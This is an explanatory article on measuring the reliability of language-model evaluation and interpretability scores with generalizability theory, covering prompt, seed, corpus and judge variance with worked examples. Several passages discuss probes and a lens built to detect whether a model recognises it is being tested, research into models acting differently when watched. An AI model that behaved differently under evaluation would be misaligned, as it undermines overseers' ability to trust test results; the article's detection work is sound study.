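# Estimating the reliability of interpretability and evaluation scores across prompts, seeds and corpora

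## What a reported score depends on

Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, report most of their findings as scores. In evaluation, they give a model a set of tasks and grade what it writes. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between receiving text and producing it, they often grade a tool that reads the model's internal states. Each score depends on the tasks, the wording, the grader and other choices, which another sensible researcher would have made differently. School exams have the same problem, since a pupil's mark depends on which questions came up and who marked the paper. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each such choice as a "facet" of the measurement and splits the variation in scores among the facets.

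Suppose a results table puts system A at 71% and system B at 69%. Both scores depend partly on chance and on choices that people could have made differently. The test might hold 1,000 questions, and its writers could have come up with another 1,000 just as good. The evaluator could have worded the instructions around each question differently. A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run. If the answers are essays rather than multiple-choice letters, the evaluator probably used another language model to mark them, and could have chosen a different one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical case in which a colleague reruns a ten-model comparison the next day with small changes of this kind, and the top two models switch order while the fourth moves up to second.

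A score from a tool that reads a model's internals also depends on the body of text used to fit the tool, called the fitting corpus. Training often starts from random numbers, which a seed determines, so the score can depend on the seed too. Some tools score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, so the researcher has to choose which subset of tokens to look at.

These choices can change how systems rank as well as their scores. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models describe an organism from another planet and are scored on the novelty of the description, compared six wordings of the same request. The rank correlation of the models' scores between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

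### Four kinds of score

The most familiar score is benchmark accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. When there is no answer key, a judge model rates each response, say from 0 to 5, or picks the better of two responses, and the score is the average rating or the win rate.

The other kinds of score are defined in terms of activations. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The values in that list at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer, and they contain what the model has computed so far.

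*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a common recipe for building a probe that detects, from a model's activations, whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The researcher collects activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. This gives a direction in activation space, and each new text gets a number for its position along that direction. Researchers usually measure how well these numbers separate the two classes with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, with ties counting half. If two test prompts get 0.9 and 0.4 and three ordinary prompts get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the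 test prompt is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Noël's score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest. A direction that ranks every ordinary prompt above every test prompt therefore scores as high as one that does the reverse, and because the score is a maximum over some 24 to 36 layers, chance alone will push it above zero.

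A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to break activations into parts without anyone naming a property in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one recognisable concept. As Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures of quality. One measures how accurately a classifier can sort texts by language or profession using a handful of features. In another, automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature in words and a second predicts from the description where the feature will be active. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study four versions of automated interpretation in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*,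 some of which are scored with the same 0-to-1 area measure as probes.

A lens turns a model's activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces all the layers after a chosen one with a single linear map. The map is the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the model's final layer, at the same position and later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a corpus of 1,000 prompts. Multiplying by the model's own output matrix then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. The older logit lens skips the map and assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Turning the token scores into a single number requires further choices. *A Model Organism for Studying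 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) added up the probability that the J-lens assigns to chosen sets of tokens, averaged over layers 24 to 58, and measured how well each total separates cases where a model behaves in a certain way from cases where it does not. It used 22 such readouts at 11 points in the text, which gives 242 possible scores for one lens on one model.

### Variance and standard error

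The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the score. A standard error is the standard deviation of an average, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one sample to another.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. With n independent questions, the standard error of the mean score is √(variance/n). If answers are marked right or wrong and a share m are correct, this becomes √(m(1 − m)/n). System A got 71% of 1,000 questions right, so its standard error is 1.4 percentage points. B's is 1.5. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 2.0 points, so A's two-point lead is about one standard error. A 95% interval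 for the gap (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from B leading by two points to A leading by six.

Running both systems on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them if the analyst takes the difference question by question, as Miller recommends. Hard questions tend to be hard for both systems, and subtracting the scores removes this shared variation. If the question-level scores of A and B correlate at 0.5, the variance of the gap halves and its standard error falls to about 1.4 points, which is still too large for the lead to be secure.

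Even when a model always gives the same answer, its score still depends on which questions were drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. A fresh draw of 100 questions would move each count by about 5, so the gap of 2 is no evidence that either model is better. Whether this error matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval, and two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

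A score's variance comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers, and Miller shows how far repeated runs can reduce the total. Let V be the variance of expected scores across questions and W the average variance of a model's answers to one question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the mean is (V + W/K)/n. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce V.

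### Why more items do not remove prompt error

The same thing happens, in a worse form, with the wording of the prompt. Write the score on one item as a sum: the system's long-run average over all items and all acceptable wordings, plus a deviation for this item, plus a deviation for this wording. Let the item deviations have variance s² and the wording deviations variance p². Now average over N items, all under one wording. The item deviations are N separate draws and partly cancel, so they contribute s²/N. The wording deviation is the same number N times over. Averaging it changes nothing, and it contributes p² in full:

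error variance = s²/N + p²

A standard error computed from the spread across items contains only the first term, because every item ran under the same wording and the data can't show how another wording would have changed the score. Suppose s is 45 points, as it is when items are marked right or wrong and the score is 71%, and that the effect of wording on the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of p = 2 points.

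| Items (N) | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | How often the "95%" interval holds the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 5.0 points | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 11% |

Adding more items with a single wording makes the interval worse, because it narrows around the average for that wording. Splitting the same number of items among V wordings remedies this by reducing the second term to p²/V. If the evaluator splits 1,000 items evenly among five wordings, the actual standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.7 points with the same number of model calls.

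Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these contests under five wordings each, and Messing used the average over all fifteen judge-wording combinations as the target. Intervals from a single judge and a single wording contained that target about as often as they should with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

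When A and B run under the same wording, any effect it has on both equally, such as raising every score by three points, cancels out of the comparison. The effect does not fully cancel if the wording suits A better than B. This unequal response, called an interaction in the theory, adds to the variance of the gap just as p² did above, and it is not divided by N. The same applies to judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that with one judge model, the reliability of a comparison has a ceiling that adding items cannot raise. Noël reaches the same conclusion for probes, where extra test items hardly help but extra prompts do.

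Sometimes p is small enough to ignore. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models get 97 to 99% on the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona, or with a constrained format, though scores that close to 100% have little room to vary. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a standard deviation of 28 points when they ran Google's Gemma-2 model on a set of science questions under twelve prompt templates, using a rigid scoring rule that compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that much of the apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Scoring can't explain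 all of it, since *Brittlebench* (2026) still finds that harmless rewordings change scores across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, enough to change rankings. The safest reading is that p depends on the whole procedure, including the scoring rule, and that an evaluator who has tried only one wording does not know its value.

### Reliability, validity and weak baselines

So far we have discussed reliability, which is whether another draw of items, wordings, judges or seeds would give the same score. A reliable score can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Suppose the author of a multiple-choice history exam made C the correct answer to 71 of the 100 questions. A program that always picks C scores 71% under any wording and any seed, but its score reflects where the author put the answers rather than knowledge of history. It would score about 71% again on a second exam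 by the same author.

A reliable score may still not be valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), following the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, describes construct validity as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is neither. Van der Ben and colleagues, who test only whether interpretation scores are consistent, call consistency a precondition for any claim of validity. But a benchmark can return the same score on every run while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in validity.

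SAE metrics are a more realistic example than the history exam. Chanin observes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's features would pass consistency tests and would even distinguish between SAEs. Detecting such a metric requires some outside knowledge of which SAE is better. Training gives a rough guide, because a trained SAE should be better than an untrained one. Two of the metrics Chanin audited delete features and measure the effect on a set of probes. When they deleted 500 features at a time, their scores fell as training went on. Rerunning them with more seeds would have made the scores more precise without correcting this error.

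A weak baseline causes a separate error by leading readers to credit the method with more than it contributed, even if the score is stable and the method detects something real. The relevant baseline is the floor, which is the score that a direction with no relevant information reaches under the same scoring rules. If the floor is 0.75, an AUROC of 0.80 is only 0.05 above it, although it is 0.30 above chance. Noël found this kind of problem in the test-recognition probes. In the standard data set, the "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples are real user requests, so the two differ in surface form regardless of how the model represents them. A direction that carried no information about testing still recovered a substantial fraction of each published score.

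## Deciding what is measured and what may vary

Before splitting up the variation in a set of scores, a researcher has to decide which part is signal and which part is error, and can't make that decision from the data. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) works through an invented set of essay marks for which two investigators get reliability coefficients of 0.74 and 0.88. The coefficients differ because the investigators want to draw different conclusions from the same marks. These choices are easiest to make in order, starting with the object of measurement and the claim about it.

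### The object and the claim

The object of measurement is what the scores should describe and compare. It is a person in Brennan's example and a model in most AI evaluations, while in interpretability it may be an SAE, a single feature or a probe. Everything else that could have been different is a condition of measurement.

The same thing can be the object in one study and a condition in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models and varies the benchmark and the scaffold (the software around a model that organises its work). In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models are the instruments, and the object they rate is a pairing of an item with an observation. The object can also be a pattern of scores. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses five instruments to measure each model's profile across a set of outcomes. The signal is how models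 differ in which outcomes they favour. If those differences change with the instrument, the measurement describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model.

The claim is usually about a ranking, a level or a difference. If a strict grader takes three points off every system, the ranking stays the same, but a statement that system A scores 71% is now wrong. Claims about levels therefore have more sources of error than claims about rankings. In Brennan's example, with three essay prompts and two raters, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²), which applies to rankings, is 0.74. The dependability coefficient (Φ), which applies to levels, is 0.68. A difference between two named systems resembles a ranking, because effects shared by both systems cancel.

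### Listing the facets

The next step is to list the facets, including any with only one level in the study, such as a single prompt, since these are the easiest to forget. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one". With a single level, a researcher can't estimate the facet's variance and counts some of it as signal.

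In Brennan's example, the variance between people is 0.25, and the variance from people responding differently to different prompts is 0.15. If everyone had written on one prompt, an analyst would have seen a variance of 0.40, with no way to separate the two parts. More than a third of the apparent variance between people would have been specific to that prompt.

### Random or fixed

A facet is random if its levels represent a larger set that the result should extend to, and fixed if the claim covers only the levels in the study. For example, prompts are random if someone repeating the work could use other prompts and still be checking the same claim.

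Brennan's two investigators disagree about whether the essay prompts may vary. One wants to generalise to other prompts, so the tendency of some people to do better on some prompts counts as error. The other would always reuse the same three prompts, so that tendency counts as a real difference between people. With three prompts, it contributes 0.05 to the variance. Counting it as signal instead of error raises the signal from 0.25 to 0.30, lowers the error from 0.09 to 0.04, and raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The marks are no more precise, and the second investigator can't draw any conclusion about other prompts. Treating every facet as fixed would make the error zero by definition, so at least one has to be random.

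Some facets are reasonably treated as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats individual raters and writing tasks as random because each represents many others. It treats rater type as fixed because it compares only two types, human and AI.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* treats both its facets, scaffold and benchmark, as random because it tests whether a model's position would hold if either changed. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the coefficient is only 0.25. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the variance, so a claim restricted to those four benchmarks would look far more reliable. Four levels of each facet are too few to estimate its effect well, and the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion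 either way.

Researchers rarely draw prompts at random from a list. They usually write a few, and "random" then means that they are willing to treat those few as typical, though readers can disagree that they are. Brennan points out that the investigator decides which conditions are admissible, and that other people have to check whether those are the conditions they care about.

### Clark's fallacy and the single prompt

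Psychologists faced the single-prompt problem half a century ago. To test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, an experimenter has to choose both people and words. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample but the words as if they were the only ones in the language. Herbert Clark criticised this in 1973, and it became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Clark writes on Stanford University's page *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration* that it leads to claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the rate of false positives was at least ten times what it should have been.

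An ordinary prompt experiment can have a false positive rate far above 5%. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite prompts get better answers than blunt ones, writes one of each, and runs both on the same questions. Politeness has no effect, but individual wordings shift the score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the gap, computed from the questions, is 1 point. The true standard deviation of the gap is then √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 points. Under the usual test, a gap of more than 1.96 points in either direction counts as an effect, and this happens 51% of the time instead of 5%.

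Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, gave the problem a general solution, a mixed model with crossed random factors. "Mixed" means that the model contains both fixed effects, which are the averages of interest, and random ones, which vary from one sampled person or stimulus to another. For the politeness experiment, the score on question i under wording w is

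y = β₀ + β₁c + Qᵢ + Dᵢc + W_w + e

Here c is +1 for polite wordings and −1 for blunt ones, so the average effect of politeness is 2β₁. Qᵢ is how easy the question is, Dᵢ is how much politeness matters for that question in particular, W_w is the deviation of the individual wording, and e is everything else. With N questions and V wordings of each sort, the variance of the estimated gap is

4σ²_D/N + 2σ²_W/V + 2σ²_e/(NV)

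Adding more questions does not shrink the middle term, and the analyst cannot estimate that term with only one wording of each sort. With ten wordings of each sort, the true standard deviation of the gap in the example falls from 3 points to at most 1.3, and the analyst can estimate the spread among wordings and include it in the test.

A later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), connects this mistake to many failed replications, in which a new sample of words or faces did not give the old result. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ from one another, as prompts plainly do.

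According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), taking one answer per prompt repeats the fallacy because run-to-run variation then looks like an effect of the prompt. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school maths problems with altered names and numbers.

### When prompts are interchangeable

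Treating prompts as draws from one set makes sense only if they are interchangeable. They should differ only in wording, with the same task, content, answer format and scoring. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should have no reason to expect one prompt to do better than another, or to suit a particular system.

Much of what people call prompt sensitivity mixes several facets. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the term for adding the phrase "Let's think step by step", switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers, and reordering the worked examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples doesn't change the task, so the orders can reasonably count as random levels of one facet. Switching the answer format changes the task and probably the scoring. Telling the model to reason first changes how it works, and there are good reasons to expect that to raise the score. Answer format and the reasoning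 instruction therefore belong in the design as fixed facets, with several wordings inside each level.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* is a harder case. It uses a plain prompt, one that asks for reasoning and one that imitates retrieved documents, and treats the three as samples from the strategies people commonly use. This is defensible if the claim is about common strategies. But three is a small sample, and the result can't show how much rewording any one of the prompts would matter.

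Prompts can also have a structure that a single list doesn't show. Noël's 36 wrappers (text placed around a task to frame it) combine six test framings with six ordinary ones. Noël found that treating them as 36 separate draws raised the coefficient from 0.26 to 0.63.

### Crossed or nested

Two facets are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as when the same raters mark all the essay prompts. If each prompt has its own raters, raters are nested within prompts. Harsh marks on prompt 2 may then come from raters who are harsh in general or who dislike prompt 2, and we can't tell which from the data. In Brennan's example, nesting reduces the number of separate variance components from seven to five.

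Nesting can improve the reliability of the final score. With two raters for each of three prompts, the nested design uses six raters instead of two, so their individual tastes average out better and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.76. However, researchers can use a crossed study to predict the reliability of a nested one but not the reverse, because a nested study doesn't provide the separate components needed. Brennan therefore recommends crossing everything in the study that estimates the components, even if later studies will be cheaper.

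### Seeds

A seed can control different facets depending on the code, though papers often report results "over five seeds" as if a seed were a single facet. It may set a network's initial weights, the order of the training data, the prompts that define a probe, the split between training and test examples, the sampling of words in a model's answer, or the random directions used as controls. A result that is stable when one of these varies can still be fragile when another does.

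Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, varied several parts of the experiment at once. They transferred tools built for one language model to another through a linear map between the two models' activations, fitted on unlabelled prompts. One of the tools is a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The score, called recovery, is the transferred tool's improvement over the second model's unaided accuracy, as a percentage of the improvement from that model's own tool. For each of five seeds, they redrew the prompts that define the tool, the task prompts added to the map's training data, the split of the general training data, and the control directions. They kept the evaluation prompts the same.

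On ARC, a set of science exam questions, average recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across the five seeds when the map's training data included answer options from only ten questions per dataset. The design can't show which of the redraws caused that spread. The choice of the ten questions probably matters a great deal, since the range was 4% to 22% with no such questions and 84% to 95% with 200. With 200, the effects of redrawing the tool's questions and the map's questions can't be separated even tentatively. Each dataset had a pool of 250 questions, of which 50 defined the tool and the other 200 went to the map, so changing one set changed the other.

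Redrawing everything together shows whether the whole procedure would give a similar result if someone repeated it, but not what a researcher should sample more of. To find that out, they would need to hold some of the draws constant while changing others, or cross them. Crossing five draws of the tool's prompts with five draws of the map's prompts would take 25 runs per pair of models and would separate the variation due to each.

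The seeds also have to be interchangeable. In their original run, seed 0, Armstrong and colleagues took the small sets of added prompts from the top of the list instead of drawing them at random. For the sentiment tool, these prompts were all positive reviews, which caused an odd bend in that seed's results that did not appear in the other four.

A narrow spread across seeds does not measure how much a score varies across other facets. Armstrong and colleagues took a direction that makes models refuse requests and transferred it between models, using a map fitted on ordinary questions. Average recovery was between 53% and 55% for every seed, but resampling the models gave a 95% interval from 37% to 70%. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a new pair of models needs the wider interval.

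Seeds are crossed with systems only if the same seed number has the same effect on each system. If the seed sets only the order of a shared training corpus, seed 3 can give two SAEs the same order. If it sets the starting weights and the SAEs have different shapes, seed 3 gives them unrelated weights, so seeds are nested within SAEs.

### Corpora and vocabulary subsets

Fitting corpora vary at two levels. The upper level is the kind of text, which can differ by genre (such as news, computer code or chat logs) or by language (such as English or Chinese). The lower level is the slice, the particular documents drawn from one kind. Researchers usually choose only a few kinds, and do so deliberately, so kind is a natural fixed facet. Slices are random and nested within kinds, since each slice belongs to only one kind. The autoscoring study has the same structure, with individual writing tasks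 nested within fixed types of task.

Armstrong and colleagues' results show why the levels should stay separate. A map fitted on one of nine subject areas predicted activations on new prompts from that area fairly well, with an average R² of 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the area's mean. On the other eight areas, the average was −1.94. Pooling all nine as interchangeable corpora would have made a large, predictable difference between subject areas look like noise between samples.

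Slices should also be independent of each other. In that study, each seed drew 600 fitting prompts per area from the same pool of 800, so two draws shared about 450. Overlapping slices give more similar results than independent ones would, so the spread between them understates the effect of choosing a different corpus.

For scores computed over part of a model's vocabulary, the main decision is whether all systems share the same subsets. If they do, subsets are crossed with systems, and a subset of unusually easy tokens raises every score together. If each system gets its own subset, subsets are nested, and one system may rank higher because its tokens were easier. Suppose subsets differ in general difficulty with a variance of 4, and in how well they suit particular systems with a variance of 1. With one subset, the error variance for ranking is 1 if systems share it and 5 if they don't.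 The error variance for a single system's absolute score is 5 in both cases, which agrees with the general result in NCME's slides. Sharing has no drawback when the systems read the same language model, but models with different vocabularies may have too few tokens in common.

### A worked layout

Suppose a researcher wants to rank four recipes for training a lens on one language model. The training seed sets only the starting weights, and the lenses have the same shape, so one seed can give all four the same starting weights. All the fitting text is of one kind, so the researcher can claim a ranking only for that kind. The design in the table that takes less compute pairs each corpus slice with a single seed.

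| | Levels | Role | Full crossing | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems (recipes) | 4 | object of measurement | meet every level of every facet | meet every prompt, subset and slice–seed pair |
| Prompts | 5 | random facet | shared by all systems | shared by all systems |
| Corpus slices | 3 | random facet within one fixed kind of text | each with all 3 seeds | each with 1 seed |
| Training seeds | 3 | random facet | each with all 3 slices | each with 1 slice |
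| Vocabulary subsets | 4 | random facet | shared by all systems | shared by all systems |
| Training runs | | | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Scoring runs (one lens, one prompt) | | | 36 × 5 = 180 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| Scores | | | 180 × 4 = 720 | 60 × 4 = 240 |
| Separate effects | | | 31 | 15 |

Training runs use most of the compute. Extra vocabulary subsets need almost no more, because the researcher can reuse the same token scores, so there is no reason to limit the number of subsets.

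Five crossed factors give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 effects, counting each factor alone and every combination. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses patients, models, prompt templates, formats and views of the data. Four factors give 15 effects. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crosses 300 people with two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, and needed 14,400 essay scores to do so.

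Even in a fully crossed design, the interaction of all the factors can't be separated from leftover error if each cell has only one score. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across benchmarks and languages, leaves the three-way interaction out of its analysis for this reason. Repeating each cell would separate the two if the scoring involves chance, for example when a model samples its answers, but repeats add no information if the pipeline always returns the same score.

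The smaller design loses much more information. Slices and seeds change together, so their separate effects and the interaction between them merge into one. The same happens to every interaction that involves either of them. For a ranking, the important loss is that the researcher can't tell whether the recipes change order because of the text or the starting weights. The researcher can still estimate how much the order would change if someone retrained the lenses on a new slice with a new seed.

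Two designs are sensible with 24 training runs, which is still a third fewer than full crossing. Six slices, each with its own seed, would give a better estimate of the joint effect. Three slices with two fresh seeds each would separate the effect of the slice from the effect of retraining on it, but wouldn't separate a seed's general effect from its effect on that particular slice.

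## Estimating the variance components and the reliability

After scoring every combination in a crossed design, a researcher can estimate how much of the variance comes from the systems and how much from each facet. Classical test theory, the older approach in psychology, treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory uses the analysis of variance to split that error by source. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), Cronbach and colleagues' 1972 monograph grew out of research they did mainly in the 1960s. Several recent AI studies take their formulas from Brennan's 2001 textbook.

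### The model and its mean squares

Suppose a researcher is comparing ten recipes for training a probe. The researcher fits each recipe on four corpora and tests each of the 40 probes under five prompts, which gives 200 accuracies in percent. The recipes are the systems, and prompts and corpora are random facets. The score of one system under one prompt with one corpus is

X = μ + S + P + C + SP + SC + PC + E

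Here μ is the average over all systems, prompts and corpora. S is how far this system's long-run average lies from μ, P is how easy the prompt is for systems in general, and C is how good the corpus is in general. SP is what this system gains or loses under this prompt beyond what S and P predict. SC and PC are the same kind of effect for system and corpus and for prompt and corpus. E contains the three-way interaction and all other noise, which we can't separate with only one score per cell. The model treats the effects as uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of seven variance components, one for each term after μ.

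Every average contains several effects, so the researcher can't observe them directly and instead computes seven mean squares. The mean square for systems is 20 times the variance of the ten system averages, each of which covers 20 scores. For system × prompt, the researcher averages the four scores of each pair, then subtracts the overall mean and the system's and the prompt's own deviations from that mean. The mean square is the sum of the squared remainders, multiplied by 4 and divided by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of remainders that can vary independently. If the scores contained only noise, all seven mean squares would be about equal.

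Each mean square has an expected value that mixes several components. Write σ²_s for the system component, σ²_sp for system × prompt, and so on. The invented results are:

| Effect | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 9 | 114 | σ²_e + 5σ²_sc + 4σ²_sp + 20σ²_s | 4 |
| Prompt | 4 | 149 | σ²_e + 10σ²_pc + 4σ²_sp + 40σ²_p | 3 |
| Corpus | 3 | 60 | σ²_e + 10σ²_pc + 5σ²_sc + 50σ²_c | 1 |
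| System × prompt | 36 | 29 | σ²_e + 4σ²_sp | 6 |
| System × corpus | 27 | 10 | σ²_e + 5σ²_sc | 1 |
| Prompt × corpus | 12 | 5 | σ²_e + 10σ²_pc | 0 |
| Residual | 108 | 5 | σ²_e | 5 |

Each component's coefficient is the number of scores that share one level of that effect. For example, each system has 20 scores, and each system–prompt pair has 4.

We estimate the variance components by setting each mean square equal to its expected value and solving, starting with the residual component, which is 5. The interaction components are (5 − 5)/10 = 0 for prompts and corpora, (10 − 5)/5 = 1 for systems and corpora, and (29 − 5)/4 = 6 for systems and prompts. For the system component, we subtract the mean squares of both interactions that involve systems from the system mean square. This removes the residual twice, so we add it back once: (114 − 29 − 10 + 5)/20 = 4. The same method gives (149 −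 29 − 5 + 5)/40 = 3 for prompts and (60 − 10 − 5 + 5)/50 = 1 for corpora.

The variance components are in squared percentage points and add up to 20. Taking square roots converts them to standard deviations in percentage points, which are 2 for the systems' long-run averages and about 2.4 for the system × prompt effects.

The variance of the ten observed averages is 114/20 = 5.7, larger than the system component of 4. The extra 1.7 is error that averaging did not remove. Stanford AIMS Lab warns against treating the spread of estimated scores as the spread of true scores, because noise in the estimates increases their spread.

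### What each component does to the ranking

The prompt and corpus components describe shifts that all ten systems share, so they affect the systems' scores but not their ranking. A prompt × corpus component would not affect the ranking either. It would mean that some prompts are especially hard for probes fitted on a certain corpus, whichever recipe produced the probes.

The system × prompt interaction can change how systems rank. Suppose system A is truly two points better than system B, and the researcher picks a prompt that lowers A by 2.4 points and raises B by the same amount. B then leads by 2.8 points. This wouldn't be unusual, since 2.4 points is one standard deviation of the interaction. For two systems picked at random, the true gap has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4) = 2.8 points, and the prompt-specific part of the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 × 6) = 3.5 points.

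The interaction component can be large even when the systems keep the same ranking, because some prompts may widen all the gaps between them, so that the best system gains and the worst loses. Brennan says that verbal interpretations of interaction components are only approximate. It helps to look at the rankings under each prompt as well as the component.

### The two coefficients

For a ranking, the error is everything that affects systems differently. With one prompt and one corpus, its variance is 6 + 1 + 5 = 12. For a level, the error also includes the effects that all systems share, so its variance is 12 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 16. Theorists call these the relative error variance, σ²_δ, and the absolute error variance, σ²_Δ. The coefficients are

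Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ) = 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25

Φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_Δ) = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.20

A D study predicts what would happen with more prompts and corpora. If the researcher averages over n_p prompts and n_c corpora, each error component shrinks by the number of its own levels in the average:

σ²_δ = σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_sc/n_c + σ²_e/(n_p n_c)

σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_p/n_p + σ²_c/n_c + σ²_pc/(n_p n_c)

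With all five prompts and all four corpora, the relative error variance is 1.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.7, the same total as before. The absolute error variance is 1.7 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. Eρ² is therefore 4/5.7 = 0.70 and Φ is 4/6.55 = 0.61.

| Prompts | Corpora | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error of one system's score | Standard error of a gap between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
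| 1 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |

Eρ² is roughly the expected correlation between the systems' scores in this study and their scores in a repeat with new prompts and new corpora. If the effects are normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen systems come out in the wrong order is arccos(√Eρ²)/π. That is 33% for one prompt and one corpus and 18% for the full average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which has several raters score models on traits such as safety, gives the common rule that 0.80 is enough for decisions about individuals. At 0.80, about one pair in seven would still be in the wrong order.

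Eρ² and Φ can differ much more than they do here. In an invented example in *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019), six people answer four items that vary widely in difficulty. Items account for 56% of the variance, and the averages over four items have an Eρ² of 0.86 but a Φ of only 0.59. The test ranks those people well, but another four items could give them all much higher or lower scores. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang) uses Φ for ratings of pupils' writing because the aim is to find out how well pupils write at each stage, which ranking the pupils wouldn't show.

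If the researcher treats the five prompts as fixed, the averaged system × prompt variance, 6/5 = 1.2, counts as system variance instead of error, and Eρ² rises from 0.70 to 5.2/5.7 = 0.91.

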